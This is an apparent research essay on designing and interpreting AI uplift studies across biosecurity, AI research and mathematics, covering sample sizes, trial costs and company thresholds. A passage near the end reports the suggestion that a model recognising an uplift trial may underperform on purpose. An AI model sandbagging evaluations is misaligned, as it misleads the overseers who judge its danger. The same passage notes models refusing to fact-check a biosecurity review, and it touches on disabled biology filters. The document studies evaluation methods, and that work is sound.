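| AI research | Engineering | Weak experiments and good ideas dropped too early | Judgement |
| Laboratory science | Hypotheses and better procedures | Slow experiments and poor choices of the next one | Resources, judgement |
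| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | No solution to most of the problems tried | Idea |

The sorting is rough. Maintainers' time counts as a resource here, for example, although checking a reported flaw also takes judgement.

The laboratory trial in the table tested novices using models from mid-2025, and other evidence is more favourable to AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. That result concerns planning, so it is consistent with the written studies. AISI also said that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is harder to reconcile with the 2025 trial, but AISI's statement gives no figure for how much more often they succeed than novices without AI.

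### Patterns and exceptions

AI usually had a plausible first plan. It had more trouble choosing between plans, noticing a fatal error or deciding what to do after a bad result, which is why judgement appears in four of the nine rows. Mathematics is the main exception, because a proof checker catches the fatal errors.

Manual skill appears in only two rows, and in the 2025 trial wrong choices held participants back about as much. The long dispute over tacit knowledge therefore covers less of the problem than its prominence suggests. But both rows concern biology or weapons, where the need for manual skill might prevent the worst outcomes.

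When AI sped up one stage, work often piled up at the next stage that needed people. Maintainers have thousands of flaws left to fix, and many scientists have more hypotheses than they can test. The self-copying tests did not show this pattern because nothing in the simulations had to wait for a person.

The cases also differ in how much a failed attempt matters. A mathematician needs one valid proof and can throw away a thousand bad ones. Someone making a weapon in secret needs every stage to work, and each failed attempt uses up materials and may attract attention. An AI that is right one time in 20 could therefore be very useful to the mathematician but of little use to the attacker. Cyberattacks are closer to mathematics, since the espionage group could try about 30 organisations and still gain from a handful of break-ins.

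### Whether cheap checking explains AI's contribution

The split between ideas and execution does not predict where AI contributed most. In AI research, agents were better at execution. In mathematics, AI supplied both ideas and execution. In the laboratory trial, it often failed at a choice that required only a computer.

How quickly and easily work can be checked is a better guide to where AI helps than whether the work involves ideas or execution. AI did best in mathematics and in breaking into computers, where a machine can quickly show whether a step has worked. It did worse where people had to judge a research paper or wait weeks for experimental results.

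A simple formula suggests why. If an idea costs g to produce and c to check, and a share h of ideas succeed, the average cost of each success is

(g + c) / h

Suppose, using invented figures, that a person's idea costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an AI's idea costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time.

| Cost of one check | Cost per success, person's ideas | Cost per success, AI's ideas |
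|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,100 | $1,100 |
| $110 | $11,100 | $11,100 |
| $10,000 | $110,000 | $1,000,100 |

The AI is far cheaper when a check costs $10 and far more expensive when a check costs $10,000, although its ideas are equally good in both cases.

The formula also explains an exception. Biologists have to test designed proteins on real samples, which is slower than checking a proof. Yet Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked. At that rate, a laboratory needs few tests per success, so slow tests are still practical.

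In other exceptions, the models did poorly even though their work was easy to check. Checks were quick in the automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, and automatic in Epoch AI's test of new training methods. But the measurements were noisy, and a check has to be reliable as well as easy to run.

It is also unclear whether easy checking helps models while they work or helped earlier, during training. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, so models may simply be better at subjects where this is possible. The nine cases, which nobody chose to test this, cannot settle the question. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same agent the same problems with and without a checker, or by limiting how many checks it may use.

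### Recording what people did

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Part of the gap comes from recording only a final score, which cannot show which stage held people back.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. These categories are useful only if researchers record what people did. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct this from notebooks. A future study could record what the AI advised on each attempt, what the participant did, whether that choice could have worked, and what happened.

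The record should include help from people outside the experiment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. A user without laboratory skills might appear to have succeeded with AI alone, even though much of the skill came from staff the user never met.

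Some company tests now score ideas and results separately. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, in which a model must invent a method for a prediction task in biology. The benchmark measures how accurate the method's predictions are and gives the method a separate grade for novelty. If the two were combined, an ordinary method that works well could get the same score as an original one that fails.

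### Varying ideas and execution separately

A two-by-two design can show how much of a difference comes from ideas and how much from execution. People and an AI each supply ideas, and each carry out both sets of ideas. The scores below are invented.

| | People carry it out | AI carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 60 | 45 |
| AI ideas | 50 | 40 |

Human ideas score 10 points higher than AI ideas when people carry them out and five points higher when AI does, an average of 7.5. People score 15 points higher than AI when carrying out human ideas and 10 points higher when carrying out AI ideas, an average of 12.5. Execution therefore matters more in this example. A study that compared only fully human projects with fully AI ones would find a gap of 20 points, the sum of the two averages, but could not show how much of it came from ideas and how much from execution.

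Human ideas also have a smaller lead over AI ideas when AI carries them out. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of who came up with the idea depends on who carries it out. It could mean that poor execution hides some of the difference between good and bad ideas.

Published studies have filled in only parts of such a table. The Stanford study had people carry out both kinds of idea, which fills the left column. Li's comparison of economics papers covers the top-left and bottom-right cells. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models carry out the same ideas, so they compared executors, but neither was human.

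A fair comparison would require researchers to assign ideas at random, allow the same time and computing power in every condition, and hide the source from graders. Several executors should work on each idea, so that one careless executor doesn't make a good idea look bad. The AI that carries out the work should also receive ideas from other models, in case it carries out its own ideas better. In one of the systems built by Si and colleagues, Claude's ideas ran successfully twice as often when Claude wrote the code as when GPT-5 did.

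Judgement is harder to test separately in this design, since the executor usually decides when to change or abandon the idea. Researchers could pause each project halfway and assign a person or an AI to choose the next step, which would make eight combinations instead of four.

With equal numbers of projects in the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many projects as detecting an average effect of the same size.

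### Adding AI alone and experts alone

Adding an AI-only group to an uplift study would show whether the users contribute anything. When Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, the best model on its own usually beat the novices using it. This suggested a problem with elicitation as well as with the model.

The success rate of experts working without AI helps show how much AI has helped novices. If novices rise from 5% to 10% on a task with AI, they have closed most of the gap to experts who succeed 12% of the time, but only about 6% of the gap to experts who succeed 90% of the time. The comparison means little unless the experts have the same time and materials as everyone else.

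An AI without a robot cannot do lab work alone, so researchers could ask a trained technician to follow its instructions exactly, without correcting them. If the technician failed, the instructions would probably be at fault. If the technician succeeded where novices failed with the same instructions, the novices probably lacked manual skill or had misunderstood the instructions. OpenAI's cloning study came close to this test, since scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions with little other guidance, but it had no novices for comparison.

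### Giving hints where work stops

A hint can show whether a person or an agent lacked the necessary knowledge or had it and failed to use it. The researcher waits until the person or agent is stuck, records that result, and then points to evidence they already have, without adding a fact or giving the answer.

Success after a hint could also come from luck or from thinking again, so some participants should get only another try or a general reminder. Others should get the full answer. The following success rates are invented.

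| Help at the stuck step | Success on the next try |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A reminder to check the work | 25% |
| A pointer to evidence already available | 60% |
| The correct decision | 85% |

The pointer adds 35 percentage points over a reminder, which suggests that many participants had the knowledge but were not using it. Giving participants the correct decision adds another 25 points, either because some lacked a fact or because the pointer was too vague. The remaining 15% fail even when they know what to do, so their problem is execution.

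Writing a good hint usually requires knowing the right answer, as it did for Reilly and colleagues, and someone working alone does not know it. A hint test therefore measures what a user or a future model might achieve with better attention, not what today's model gives someone working alone.

### How many people a trial needs

Rare successes make uplift hard to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

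n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 10%,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The trial would need about 860 people in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% significance level for new claims about cause and effect, which would require more people.

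| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People per group at 5% | People per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 733 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 123 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 134 |

Active Site's groups of 77 and 76 were large enough to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 20%, but not one from 5% to 10%. A trial that size would detect the smaller rise only about 22% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the rise, because the observed gap would have to exceed eight percentage points to be statistically significant, and the true gap would be five.

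Other studies have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study of eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. If a study has two groups of four and each person either passes or fails, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if everyone in one group passes and everyone in the other fails. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises company studies for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods that make the studies hard to compare.

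A study needs fewer participants if the task is easier. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 20% to 40% takes 79 people per group, less than a fifth of the number needed to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%. But making the task easier may remove the stage that matters, as may have happened at Los Alamos. Measuring each stage is a better compromise, because more people reach the early stages. Researchers should choose a few measures in advance, since testing 20 would produce one false alarm on average.

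Careful observation in a small study can still show where people get stuck and why, which helps researchers design the larger trial. But a study of ten people is too small to show how much AI raises the success rate.

### What the 2025 trial cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Righetti's essay for METR. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 864 people would cost about $10.7 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because much of the expense is fixed.

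The amount is not unusual for a biology evaluation. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can rerun benchmarks on each new model, but models now outscore experts on many of them within months. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, although some difficult ones still separate the newest models.

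Staff and time were harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. During the eight weeks participants spent in the laboratory, companies released four new frontier models. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this.

Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each release. Each trial would test several models together and show whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. A trial could also run continuously, recruiting people as new models come out.

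The plan depends on companies being able to reverse a decision. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because building them can take months.

MATS's *Active Site*, a project page from a research fellowship programme, says the group expects to have data from a new novice study in 2026. It also proposes using participants' records to build a simulated laboratory for testing new models quickly. The simulation would cost little to rerun, but it could be wrong about a model that gives a kind of advice no participant received.

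### Why a trial can be too low or too high

A trial can understate what a model will make possible even if participants use it well. Righetti notes that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, and by then the trial is over. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that access to several models can help participants, because they can ask one model to check another.

Motivation may also matter, since a participant paid by the hour can stop after a bad week, while a determined attacker may keep going for years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform, and that this could explain a dip in the results for Claude Opus 4.6. That trial's different schedule could also explain the dip. Refusals also lower a model's measured performance. When Turner asked AI agents to fact-check the biosecurity review, nearly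 every model eventually refused because of the subject.

Other features of a trial make real misuse look easier than it is. Active Site's ready-made laboratory helped both groups, so it could overstate the absolute risk without necessarily overstating AI's share of it. Switching off the models' biology filters helps only the group with AI, so it overstates AI's effect for people who cannot get round the safeguards, though not for those who can.

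Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by varying the conditions. For example, they could train some participants for four hours and others for four weeks, then compare the uplift. If the uplift doubled with the longer training, the original result would reflect the users more than the model.

### Novices or experts

A review in May 2026 found no trial of whether AI improves experienced people's laboratory work, and nobody appears to have published one since. Active Site has studied novices again and lists expert uplift only as an area it is considering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions junior researchers who edited genes with a system called CRISPR-GPT, but describes no comparison group.

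The best argument for studying novices is how many there are. Suppose a country has 200 million adults without laboratory training and 200,000 with it, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a catastrophic attack. That makes about 200 novices and 0.2 experts. For the two groups to pose the same risk, a novice's chance of success would have to be 1,000 times lower than an expert's. Novices are also easier to recruit for studies, and they start from a similar level, which makes study groups easier to compare.

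Past attackers often had some expertise, though. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experienced people can also ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model first. If so, waiting for novices to succeed would give a late warning. But experts have less to gain on tasks they can already do, where AI might only save them time.

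*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. There are also far more of them than there are specialists. They are probably the most useful group to test next, particularly because company thresholds often refer to people with a basic technical background.

Experts differ widely in skill, which makes two small groups hard to compare. A crossover design avoids this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. If ρ is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks, the crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, 15 experts could replace 100. But experts who use AI first may remember what it taught them, which would make the gain from AI look too small.

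Even this trial design works best for known procedures. Righetti expects trials of expert teams on new designs to be much harder, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as success and would need stricter oversight.

### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies use uplift thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. How a threshold is worded determines which studies are relevant to it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. Its threshold for new weapons is about whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need.

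Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The framework defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compared the model with tools available in 2021. A model reached the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself complete the whole process without human intervention. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework instead referred to actors with low to medium resources and to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

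| Threshold | Measurement that would bear on it most |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Laboratory trial with people who have basic training |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Teams with AI compared with teams that include a specialist |
| OpenAI, "High" | Laboratory trial whose control group has only tools from 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Expert trials, and tests of AI alone in an automated laboratory |
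| Google DeepMind | Success rates at every stage, combined with estimates of who would try and how much harm would follow |

The choice of comparison could change the answer. A control group with today's internet may do better than one limited to tools from 2021, so the same model could show little uplift compared with the first group and still meet OpenAI's 2025 definition.

None of these thresholds includes a number. "Significant" and "meaningful" could refer to a rise from 5% to 10% or from 5% to 50%, so two people could accept the same trial result and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Companies could choose, before a trial begins, how large an effect would count. The whole confidence interval would have to fall below that size to show that a model is under the threshold.

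Uplift also depends on the stage of the work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that uplift is already large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for the full chain of work. A model could therefore cross a threshold for information years before it crosses one for making a weapon. Some newer tests have no threshold. OpenAI had a model carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but said it did not yet have an "indicative threshold" for concerning uplift.

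Thresholds for AI research have a similar ambiguity. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its "High" level for self-improvement as an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer. An AI could reach that level through execution alone. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress does not specify whether the gain comes from ideas or from engineering. A two-by-two study would help explain such a gain, but only measuring the company's overall progress could show that it had happened.
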